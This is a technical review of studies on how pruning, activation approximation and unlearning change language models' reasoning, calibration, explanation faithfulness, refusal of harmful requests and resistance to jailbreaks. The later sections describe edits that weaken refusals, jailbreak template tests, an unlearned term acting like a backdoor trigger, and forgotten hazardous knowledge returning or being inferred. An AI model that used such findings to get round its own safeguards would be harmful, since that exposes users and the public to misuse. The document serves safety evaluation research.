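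After fine-tuning, fewer than 4% of answers looped. On the problem about primes, the fine-tuned model no longer repeated itself, but it chose 11 as the prime and answered 5 instead of 110. Phrases about checking work or going back a step, which had become rarer in s1.1-7B's output after pruning, also returned to about their original frequency. A developer who looked only for loops, or skimmed the reasoning for signs of care, would have thought the failed repair had worked.

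### Errors in single steps

Some of the damage is to basic skills. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Removing certain layers sharply lowered maths and coding scores but barely changed the quality of summaries. With a layer near the sharpest drops removed, Qwen and Llama still wrote fluent text. One pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day each, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192.

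Shrestha and colleagues separated arithmetic from the difficulty of writing a long answer by asking questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checking only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama reduced accuracy even on this test. Removing certain other layers made models write code that won't run because its brackets are unmatched.

Small losses like these add up over a long solution. Suppose an edit raises the chance of an error at each step from 0.1% to 1%, and the model never corrects its mistakes. A five-step solution would be right 95% of the time, down from 99.5%, but a 200-step solution would be right only 13% of the time, down from 82%. Real models correct some of their errors, so the decline would be less steep, but pruned models also seem to check their work less.

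### Lost ability or lost reliability

A lower score on the first attempt can mean that a model can no longer solve some problems or that it solves them less often. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, tried to distinguish these cases by giving models up to 2,048 attempts at each maths problem and usually 512 at each coding problem. Their results partly contradict the idea that pruning destroys reasoning.

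They used a measure called pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right, averaged over all the problems. If c of a model's n answers to a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 10 answers are right, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, pass@k becomes coverage, the share of problems the model solves at least once.

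Song and Zheng removed half of the experts, half of the feed-forward neurons or about half of the layers from two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash. They did no retraining. The table shows how much of its original coverage each model kept, on average, across two maths and two coding tests:

| Half removed | Weights used per token, Qwen (billions) | Coverage kept, Qwen (%) | Coverage kept, GLM (%) |
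|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.95 | 100 | 100 |
| Experts | 2.94 | 100.6 | 100.4 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 2.38 | 48.4 | 18.8 |
| Layers | 1.73 | 9.4 | 5.4 |

With half their experts removed, both models could still solve about as many problems as before, but less reliably. Overall coverage did not drop for either model, but first-attempt accuracy fell to 92.8% of its original level for Qwen and 75.8% for GLM.

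The second column helps explain why experts are easier to remove than neurons or layers. The router still picks the same number of experts for each token, but from a smaller selection, so the model does almost as much computation as before. Removing neurons or layers takes away computation that every token would have used. However, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, a third model, lost most of its coverage on competition maths after half of its experts were removed.

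For layers, Song and Zheng's results mostly agree with Wang and colleagues'. Removing 10% of Qwen's layers mainly made it less reliable. Its first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 69.6% to 48.1%, but it still solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once, compared with 29 before. Removing 30% eliminated most of its ability to solve the problems. First-attempt accuracy fell to 0.4%, and the model solved only three problems.

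### The price of a rare correct answer

High coverage is worth little if a model needs hundreds of attempts. Song and Zheng calculated how many attempts per problem Qwen needed to reach 90% of its original coverage on AIME 2026:

| Experts removed | Attempts needed | Tokens generated, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.12 |
| 80% | 1,319 | 59.63 |

With 80% of the experts removed, the average answer was about 10% shorter, but the model needed so many more attempts that it wrote nearly 60 times as much text. The attempt counts are imprecise because there were only 30 problems. With 75% removed, for example, the estimate was 246 attempts, with a 95% interval from 23 to 824.

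Users also need to know which answer is right. With 75% of its experts removed, Qwen solved 29 of the 30 problems at least once, but its most common answer was right for only 20 of them, down from 27. Someone who asks a medical question once gets one answer, so first-attempt accuracy better shows how an edit affects users. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, matters more when a computer can check each answer, such as by running tests on code.

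A few correct answers among thousands may also be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about an 87% chance of getting the right one within 2,048 attempts. In one case Song and Zheng examined, a pruned model's only correct answer to a problem came from two errors that cancelled out. But luck doesn't explain the result when half the experts were removed. The original Qwen solved 22 of the AIME problems on at least half of its attempts, and the pruned copy still did so for 21 of them.

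As with Martra and colleagues' bias scores, changes in opposite directions can offset each other in the total. On Minerva, a set of 272 maths and science problems, removing 80% of Qwen's experts raised coverage from 226 problems to 235, with 23 gained and 14 lost. Differences in grading may account for some of these changes, and the pruned model might solve some of the lost problems with more attempts.

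### Is there a safe amount of neuron pruning?

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed feed-forward neurons from four Qwen2.5 models, two specialised in maths and two in code. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the model's speciality than on reading-comprehension questions and everyday dialogue. Then they deleted the lowest-scoring 5% to 35%. They report a threshold at around 15% to 20%, beyond which accuracy falls faster and models increasingly fail to stop writing or get stuck in loops. Two of the four models show how rough that threshold is:

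| Neurons removed (%) | 7B maths model, accuracy (%) | 7B maths model, loops or failures to stop (%) | 1.5B code model, accuracy (%) | 1.5B code model, loops or failures to stop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5 | 0.5 | 62.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 93.3 | 0.7 | 47.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 92.2 | 2.4 | 45.1 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 89.2 | 16.9 | 38.4 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 85.7 | 27.5 | 32.9 | 18.0 |
| 30 | 68.7 | 99.7 | 19.5 | 54.0 |

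The small code model lost a quarter of its accuracy at the first removal step. The maths model's accuracy declined gradually until 25% of the model had been removed, then dropped by 14 points. A developer who relied on a rule such as "removing up to 15% is safe" would have badly damaged the code model.

Looping was an early warning sign in the maths model but a late one in the code model. At 15% removal, the maths model's accuracy had fallen by only five points, but one answer in six looped or failed to stop. Many of these answers were correct, because the model solved the problem and then kept writing. The code model lost 15 points of accuracy without looping.

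Siam and colleagues also did the reverse and deleted the neurons most specific to each model's speciality, which is closer to what a safety fix does. The models were close to failure after losing about 5% of their neurons and useless at their speciality after about 10%, while their answers to the other questions changed much less. So if a safety fix happens to select neurons that reasoning depends on, a threshold from ordinary pruning will greatly overstate how many it can delete before reasoning fails.

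### Which tests detect damage early

Multiple-choice tests of knowledge usually don't reveal damage until much of a model has been removed. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes an experiment in which Llama-2-70B's scores on MMLU and a set of yes-or-no questions stayed flat until 40% to 50% of its layers were removed, then fell sharply. By comparison, Qwen3-8B was failing at competition maths after losing two of its 36 layers.

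The difference also shows up within a single edited model. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned it on answers written by the original model. It kept these shares of its original scores:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four answers | 98 |
| ARC-Challenge | Choose an answer to a science question | 88 |
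| GSM8K | Write out the solution to a school maths problem | 76 |
| HumanEval+ | Complete a short program | 63 |
| MBPP+ | Write a short program from a description | 39 |

Multiple-choice tests are insensitive to lost ability partly because a model can still get some answers right by guessing. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, the original Llama scored 74%. A model that had lost the ability completely and guessed every time would still score about 50%, or about 68% of the original score.

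The usual scoring method also affects what a test can detect, because a model that only ranks the given options cannot make an error halfway through an answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) compared ranking with written answers on the same MMLU questions, and concluded that which layers look important depends on the scoring method as well as on the task and the model. Having the model write its answers is therefore an easy way to make an existing test more informative.

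Accuracy falls earlier on problems that need long answers, even when the original model solves them reliably. Song and Zheng took 28 coding problems that Qwen had solved on every attempt and split them in half by the length of its original answers. After they removed 30% of the feed-forward neurons, accuracy was 65% on the half with shorter answers and 30% on the half with longer ones. The pattern was less consistent for maths. Coverage did not yet show the damage, since the model still solved all 14 of the longer problems at least once.

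The most sensitive tests in these studies are therefore competition maths and demanding coding problems, scored on the first attempt. School maths and short programs come next, and multiple-choice knowledge tests are the least sensitive. The order isn't fixed, since the small code model got worse at short programs early on.

Sensitive tests can also be noisy. If a model tries each of 30 AIME problems once and gets 60% right, its score has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a developer could easily miss the small loss that a narrow safety fix might cause. Repeating each problem many times reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but the developer needs a larger set of problems to tell whether the loss extends beyond those 30.

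## How confidence and refusal change while accuracy holds

Maths and coding tests count right answers, so they can't detect whether a model has become more confident in its wrong answers or more likely to help with a crime. Both changes have appeared in pruned models whose accuracy barely changed. In other pruned models, calibration or refusal improved, so a developer can't predict whether pruning will make them better or worse.

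### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of confidence calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |aⱼ − cⱼ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nⱼ is the number in bin j, aⱼ is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and cⱼ is the average confidence across the bin. On a multiple-choice test, confidence is usually the probability the model gives to the option it chooses.

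A model that is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If pruning raises its confidence to 97% and lowers its accuracy to 88%, ECE rises to 0.09, although accuracy has fallen by only two points. If pruning instead lowers both confidence and accuracy to 60%, ECE is zero again, even though the model is much worse.

The bins keep overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another. Suppose a model is 95% confident in half its answers and gets 85% of them right, and is 65% confident in the other half and gets 75% right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, but they differ by ten points in each bin, so ECE is 0.10. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

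### Calibration after removing attention layers

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, measured expected calibration error (ECE) in five models on eight datasets while removing up to 16 attention layers from each model. They left the feed-forward blocks in place. They first removed the attention layers that changed the model's internal vector least on eight passages of web text, and they did not retrain the models afterwards.

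Accuracy was mostly stable at first, falling by less than six points in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset when eight attention layers were deleted. But Tropeano and colleagues count calibration as worsening in 22 of the 24 combinations for Mistral and the two Llama models, compared with only 9 of the 16 for the two Qwen models. The combinations where it did not worsen were mainly in sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive or negative.

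In some cases, accuracy and calibration declined together. Mistral's ECE on easy science questions rose from 0.077 to 0.089 with eight attention layers removed and to 0.205 with 16, while its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 79.8% and then 59.2%. In others, they moved separately:

| Model | Test | Attention layers removed | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0 | 77.7 | 0.029 |
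| Llama-2 7B | BoolQ | 11 | 75.9 | 0.087 |
| Llama-2 7B | BoolQ | 15 | 68.8 | 0.018 |
| Llama-2 7B | RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0 | 62.8 | 0.032 |
| Llama-2 7B | RTE | 8 | 59.9 | 0.131 |
| Mistral 7B | SST-2 (film reviews) | 0 | 68.9 | 0.105 |
| Mistral 7B | SST-2 | 1 | 79.0 | 0.213 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0 | 88.3 | 0.090 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Rotten Tomatoes | 14 | 81.1 | 0.039 |
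| Qwen-3 4B | SST-2 | 0 | 89.9 | 0.088 |
| Qwen-3 4B | SST-2 | 13 | 89.9 | 0.023 |
| Qwen-3 4B | SST-2 | 16 | 50.9 | 0.461 |

Removing 11 attention layers from Llama-2 tripled its ECE on BoolQ but lowered its accuracy by less than two points. With 15 layers removed, ECE was lower than in the original model, although accuracy had dropped by nine points. Both results are consistent with an average confidence of about 67%. If so, the model first became underconfident, and removing more layers then lowered its accuracy to match its confidence.

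On RTE, the same model probably became overconfident. If its probabilities for the two options add up to 100%, its confidence in the one it chooses is at least 50%, so underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE of 0.131 at 59.9% accuracy. This result is less certain than the one for BoolQ because RTE has only 277 questions, and even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of a few hundredths on such a small test. Tropeano and colleagues tested the changes in accuracy for statistical significance, but not the changes in ECE.

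ECE can rise even when a model improves. Removing one attention layer made Mistral ten points more accurate on SST-2 but doubled its ECE. The model seems to have become more accurate without becoming more confident. Overconfidence alone can't explain the higher ECE, because average confidence would have to exceed 100%. A developer who saw only the ECE would have thought the edit had done harm.

### When a lower error misleads

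In the Qwen results on sentiment, calibration improved but accuracy fell. With 14 attention layers removed, Qwen-3 8B's ECE on Rotten Tomatoes fell by more than half, but it misclassified about 189 reviews in every 1,000, up from 117. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning lowered both confidence and accuracy and narrowed the gap between them. Someone who relies on the model's classifications is worse off, even though its stated confidence is now closer to its actual accuracy.

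Some of the calibration gains look real. With 13 attention layers removed, Qwen-3 4B was as accurate on SST-2 as the original and much better calibrated. But removing three more reduced its accuracy to about chance and raised its ECE to 0.461, so good calibration after the first 13 did not show that more layers could be removed safely.

Stable accuracy can mislead too. Llama-2's accuracy on SST-2 was already near chance before pruning, so it had little room to fall. It went from 49.4% to 49.1% with 16 attention layers removed, but the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.250 to 0.391.

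Calibration and accuracy were more erratic on datasets whose answers are one or two tokens long, such as "positive". Tropeano and colleagues suggest that longer answers average out some of the noise that pruning adds. In Llama-3 8B, removing nine attention layers instead of eight raised ECE on a set of tweets from 0.082 to 0.304 and cut accuracy from 62.4% to 38.7%, so a developer who tested only with eight removed would have had no warning of the change.

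### Explanations that stop matching the model

Tropeano and colleagues also tested how faithfully explanations reflect what the model relied on. They used two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, to rank the words in a prompt by their apparent influence on the answer. They then deleted the top-ranked words, which should sharply lower the model's confidence if the explanation is faithful.

On BoolQ, Llama-2's average fall in confidence was 0.282 before pruning and 0.112 with eight attention layers removed, while accuracy dropped by about one point. In Llama-3, removing one attention layer reduced the average fall from 0.384 to 0.088, but with four removed it was 0.342. Lower overall confidence may explain part of such a change, because a model that starts out less confident has less confidence to lose.

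The explanations agreed with human judgements about as well as before, so a person reading them would probably not notice that they had become less faithful.

### Recalibrating an edited model

Developers can often correct a model's confidence without changing its answers. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's score zᵢ for each option by a number T, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

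pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

If a model scores "yes" two points higher than "no", it gives "yes" a probability of 88% at temperature T = 1 and 73% at T = 2, but "yes" is still its answer. Developers choose T using questions with known answers. Recalibrating the original Qwen-3 8B this way might have lowered its ECE without reducing its accuracy, which weakens the case for pruning as a way to improve calibration.

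A temperature fitted before an edit may be wrong afterwards. Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. It represents each image as 576 tokens, and they kept only 64. This removes part of the input and leaves the model's components intact, so it is only an analogy for component deletion. They fitted the temperatures on half the images and tested them on the other half, asking whether particular objects were present:

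| How the 64 tokens were chosen | ECE, no scaling | ECE, original model's temperature | ECE, refitted temperature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 tokens kept | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.801 |
| Most attention inside the language model (FastV) | 0.214 | 0.178 | 0.041 | 0.674 |
| Most attention, in three stages (PDrop) | 0.173 | 0.124 | 0.066 | 0.735 |
| Most different from each other (DivPrune) | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.812 |

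The original model's temperature left FastV and PDrop badly calibrated and made DivPrune worse. Refitting lowered every ECE to 0.07 or less.

Refitting did not improve AUROC, shown in the last column. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. On yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling changes the confidences but not their order, so it can't help a user pick out the wrong answers. Without scaling, 24% of the FastV answers with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 5.7% for the original model.

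A different correction, which also accounted for whether the answer was "yes" or "no", raised FastV's AUROC to 0.832. It worked because most of the mistakes were "no" answers about objects that were present. Tan and colleagues note that this correction has no direct counterpart for open-ended answers.

When pruning removed every token showing the object in question, accuracy fell from 59% to 17%, but average confidence went from 80% to 82%. The input contained no sign that evidence was missing. Deleting a component may have a different effect, since Llama-2's confidence on BoolQ seems to have fallen after attention layers were removed. A developer who has deleted part of a model should still refit the temperature and check AUROC.

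### When pruning made jailbreaks harder

Research on pruning and refusal began with a hopeful result. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) pruned only the attention weights in three 7B models, then put 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates. They used Wanda, a method that scores each weight by its size times the strength of the inputs that reach it and deletes the lowest-scoring weights.

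In Llama-2 Chat, refusals increased as pruning rose to 20%, while the MMLU score fell by less than a point. At 30%, the model resisted jailbreaks less well than the original. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, the least safe of the three before pruning, did not improve. Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning helps only models with enough safety training. None of their benchmarks measures over-refusal, so the pruned Llama-2 may also have refused more harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues later found over-refusal after much narrower pruning.

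Their other tests are weaker evidence. When they put requests from AdvBench into the same templates, the original model already refused 5,699 of 5,720, and the model pruned by 20% refused 5,706. An automated attack succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the original model and on none at 30% pruning. They report this difference as statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for samples this small, gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. At 40% pruning, the attack again succeeded on 4 of 10 requests.

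*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu et al., 2024), another early study, proposed judging compressed models on several dimensions of safety. Perplexity was then a standard test of pruned models.

### When pruning weakened refusal

Later work has more often found losses. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) studied Probe Pruning, a method that selects which parts of the model to skip while it runs. It sends a small sample of the prompt's tokens a few layers ahead, estimates which channels matter, and drops the rest. A channel is one of the numbers that enter a weight matrix, so dropping it disables a whole column of weights.

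At a pruning ratio of 30%, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 38% of prompts from a jailbreak collection with Probe Pruning and 32% with random pruning. Patel and colleagues also compared the pruned model's decisions with the original's. With Probe Pruning, the model wrongly accepted requests 31% of the time according to their table, or 35% according to their text. The rate was lower for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, at 17% in the table.

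Their remedy compares each prompt's channel activity with stored averages for harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt looks harmful, the method first keeps the channels that are most active on harmful prompts, then chooses the rest as usual. This raised Llama's refusal rate to 57% at the same pruning ratio. The pruned model's decisions also matched the original model's more often, so it wasn't just refusing more prompts indiscriminately.

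Patel and colleagues protect channels that are active on harmful prompts because they expect the channels that produce refusals to be among them. Si and colleagues' safety fix deletes weights that are unusually active during unsafe answers, so it may remove some of the model's safeguards.

With Probe Pruning, toxicity, or how abusive a model's language is, rose and then fell as the pruning ratio increased. Llama's score peaked at 0.044 at a ratio of 20%, compared with about 0.0075 for the original model, and Qwen's reached 0.08. Patel and colleagues suspect that scores fell at higher ratios because the text had become flatter and less coherent, which a toxicity classifier may score as less toxic.

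### Capability, reliability and safety together

The broadest comparison comes from von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, who tested several ways of compressing Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their pruned models had lost half of their weights. The table shows how much of its original score each kept, with 100 meaning no change. In the "2 in 4" rows, the method deleted two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some chips can use to run faster:

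| Model and pruning method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda | 83.7 | 40.2 | 100.7 | 85.0 | 94.7 |
| Llama, Wanda, 2 in 4 | 61.1 | 30.7 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 86.9 |
| Llama, SparseGPT | 85.5 | 47.5 | 100.9 | 70.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen, Wanda | 90.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 58.2 | 107.9 |
| Qwen, Wanda, 2 in 4 | 82.8 | 50.5 | 89.3 | 75.1 | 105.6 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT | 93.4 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 67.1 | 104.9 |

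After ordinary Wanda pruning, Llama lost most of its reasoning but none of its safety score, while Qwen kept far more of its reasoning but lost nearly a quarter of its safety score. In Qwen, the 2-in-4 pattern damaged reasoning more than ordinary pruning did, but safety less. A developer who chose the pruned Qwen with the best reasoning would therefore have got the one with the worst safety score.

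Von Rad and colleagues studied 17 compressed models, including some made without pruning, and found almost no correlation between retained capability and retained safety (−0.04). Capability's correlations with fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not statistically significant either, but a correlation must be about 0.5 to reach significance with 17 models, so moderate links are possible. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with capability (0.73 to 0.90).

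The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal, so Llama could score 100.7 even if its refusals had changed. Changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, as in Martra and colleagues' bias totals.

### Why the direction differs

To refuse a disguised request, a model has to recognise the harmful part and not be distracted by the disguise. Pruning can weaken either ability. Hasan and colleagues found that in pruned Llama-2 models, more of the attention to the harmful words in a prompt came from other harmful words, and less came from the surrounding jailbreak text. Both this effect and resistance to jailbreaks peaked at 20% pruning. This fits their view that moderate pruning made the disguise less effective, but it doesn't prove that the change in attention caused the extra refusals.

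A model can also fail to recognize harmful requests. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that speed up models by approximating their activations, including one that sets small activations to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, such approximations raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.19% to 69.23% (from 1 to 360 of 520 requests), with almost no effect on the model's usefulness. The errors moved the model's internal vectors for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. These methods don't delete components, but deleting a component also changes the activations that later layers receive.

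The effect on safety depends on which part of the model is changed. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in the first few layers hurt safety most and errors in late layers hardly affected it. In Hasan and colleagues' tests, pruning only attention weights raised resistance to jailbreaks more than pruning feed-forward weights or all weights. Researchers still disagree about which attention heads support refusal.

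The data used to score weights may make the effect on refusal partly a matter of chance. Wanda and SparseGPT normally use ordinary web text, which contains few refusals. Whether they delete a weight that matters mainly for refusing would then depend on what else the weight does in that model. This might explain why the same method spared Llama's safety score and damaged Qwen's. When von Rad and colleagues scored weights with maths and science questions, the pruned Llama's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 36.9% to 55%. Adding harmful requests and refusals to the scoring data might protect refusal in the same way, but they did not try this.

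Studies also score broken answers differently. Hasan and colleagues counted an irrelevant or inadequate answer as a successful jailbreak unless the model had refused, while a toxicity classifier may count garbled text as harmless. The same damage could therefore make a model look less safe in one study and safer in another.

The effect of pruning on calibration depends mostly on the model's initial calibration and on whether it is retrained afterward. If pruning lowers confidence, it can improve calibration in an overconfident model and worsen it in an underconfident one. Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, found that pruning consistently improved calibration in image classifiers, but they retrained each network after pruning. Tropeano and colleagues did not retrain their language models, and a safety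 fix that only deletes components doesn't include retraining either.

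## Unlearning tests: nearby knowledge, harmless questions and relearning

Unlearning usually trains a model further instead of deleting parts of it, so it can change weights throughout the network. Its side effects overlap with those of deletion. Unlearning one subject can damage the model's knowledge of related facts, its answers to harmless questions, its refusal behaviour and the probabilities it assigns to ordinary words. The forgotten knowledge also often returns when someone trains the model on something else.

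### Three ways to make a model forget

Most methods minimise a loss with two parts:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises if its behaviour on the retain set changes. The number λ sets the balance between the two losses. A common retain loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's.

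Gradient ascent has the simplest forget loss. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives unwanted answer y to prompt x, then:

forget loss = average of log π(y|x)

This loss has no lowest value, so training keeps reducing the answer's probability long after the model has stopped giving it. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used gradient ascent without a retain loss to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr 7B. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 63.7% to 24.7%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.1% to 25.3%. Both tests have four options per question, so the model did about as well as random guessing on each.

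Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as the model forgets. It compares the current probability with the original model's, using the ratio r = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x):

forget loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log r)

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). The multiplier is 1 at the start, when r = 1. If every token of a ten-token answer has become ten times less likely, r is 10⁻¹⁰, and with β = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.18. If β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

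Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal vectors. At a chosen layer, h is the vector for a token, u is a fixed random direction of length one, and c sets how far to push:

total loss = α_f × average of ‖h(forget) − cu‖² + α_r × average of ‖h(retain) − h_ref(retain)‖²

On forget-set text, the first term moves the vector towards a meaningless target that later layers can't use. The second term keeps the vectors for retain-set text where they were in the original model. The method depends on this second term. In Yang, Zhong and colleagues' tests, the model scored 57.2% on MMLU after RMU with retain data, but only 25.5% without it.

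### The WMDP benchmark

The usual safety test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons or attack computer systems. Researchers want accuracy on it to fall towards 25%, the level expected from random guessing, while MMLU accuracy stays the same.

WMDP tests knowledge that models picked up in their original training. Another common benchmark, TOFU, tests facts about invented authors, so researchers first have to fine-tune the model on those facts. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) found that this fine-tuning substantially reduced instruction following before any unlearning began, which makes later damage harder to interpret.

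WMDP has weaknesses too. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, suspected that a model can guess some answers from their wording. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which accuracy recovered after retraining, but in only one of the seven other questions they checked. The sample is too small to settle the matter.

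### What multiple-choice scores miss

Fan and colleagues applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO and RMU worked equally well when judged by WMDP accuracy (28% and 27%). The researchers then asked for written answers and used another model to check whether each one implied the correct answer. This was true of 70% of the original model's answers, 16% of RMU's and 2% of NPO's.

NPO's score is low partly because the method damaged the model's ability to write. Given one WMDP question, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string, while the RMU model wrote an ungrammatical phrase that didn't answer the question. NPO had also lowered the scores of all four answer letters to about the same level, so the model's choice of a wrong letter was nearly arbitrary. A developer who saw only the letter would have concluded that the model had lost one piece of knowledge.

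Tests that required written answers also revealed more damage to general ability. Fan and colleagues found that models trained with NPO and similar methods lost much more on instruction following and school maths than on multiple-choice tests. They may understate how much MMLU, a multiple-choice test, can detect, since NPO scored 46% on it and RMU 60% in their own results. MMLU was less informative about a version of preference training (DPO) that teaches the model to prefer refusing questions on the forgotten subject. The DPO model did no better on MMLU than the NPO group, but its instruction following and maths stayed close to the original model's.

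### Neighbouring facts

None of those tests specifically measures knowledge close to the forget set. Sondej and Yang examined a simple case, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in a model with 1 billion weights. They compared the weight changes that would weaken this fact with those that would weaken others. By this estimate, the update would weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact. This unintended damage would be greater than the intended effect in other languages, since the update would weaken the Paris fact only 54% as strongly in German, 48% in Spanish and 16% in Russian.

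Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured this kind of damage directly. They unlearned 200 facts and then asked about 2,000 nearby ones, such as other facts about the same person or company. For each, the model answered "yes", "no" or "unknown", and they counted how often its answer stayed the same. The table shows some results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with forgetting scored from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

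| Method | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged (%) | MMLU (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.80 | 26.2 | 63.3 | 56.5 |
| NegGrad+ (ascent plus retain data) | 0.96 | 17.5 | 62.7 | 55.3 |
| SCRUB (imitates the original on retain data) | 0.96 | 14.5 | 63.8 | 57.2 |
| NPO, small add-on weights only | 0.69 | 93.6 | 63.3 | 56.5 |

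In three of these runs, most of the model's answers about nearby facts changed, while its general scores hardly moved. A developer who checked only MMLU and BBH would have approved all four runs.

The low figures may have come from models learning to avoid saying "yes" rather than losing thousands of facts, because Wei and colleagues trained them on questions in the same yes-or-no format as the test. However, the NPO run used the same format without this problem. When the researchers unlearned plain sentences instead, about 93% or more of the nearby answers usually survived in Llama, but no forgetting score exceeded 0.21, so the damage may have been small because the model forgot very little.

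Some nearby facts also make it possible to recover the forgotten one. After unlearning, one model was no longer confident that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to a property company and that company to the building. Another language model could infer the missing fact from these two links. Developers therefore have to decide which nearby facts to preserve, because preserving all of them can undo the unlearning.

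### A forgotten term as a trigger

Unlearning can make a model fail on a harmless question just because it contains a word from the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang et al., 2025) tested this by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. The question and the right answer stayed the same, so a model that knew the answer should still have chosen it.

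Accuracy fell in every unlearned version of Zephyr 7B. Relative to the original model's accuracy, the drop was 19% with RMU and 28% to 51% with two versions of NPO. The largest drop, 58%, came with a version of DPO. The same models did much better on the unaltered questions, so an ordinary MMLU test would have missed most of the problem.

The term "SARS-CoV-2" acts much like a backdoor trigger. During unlearning, it appears repeatedly in text where the loss rewards disrupted vectors. It rarely appears in a harmless context in the retain set, which is general text from Wikipedia. Training can therefore lower the loss by linking the term itself to disruption, without distinguishing dangerous virology from a question about when a museum reopened after the pandemic. When the term appears later, the disruption spreads through the remaining layers and can change an unrelated answer.

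As Dang and colleagues expected, accuracy on the altered questions fell as c, the size of the push in RMU, increased. Deeper layers need a larger c for effective unlearning, so they recommend applying RMU at earlier layers.

Their remedy trains the model to match the original model's vectors or token scores for retain-set text, after adding small random noise to them. This makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances like those a forgotten term causes. The remedy recovered 34% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 61% for one version of NPO and 18.5% for the other. Most scores on eight other tests changed by less than a point, though one model lost 2.6 points on TruthfulQA.

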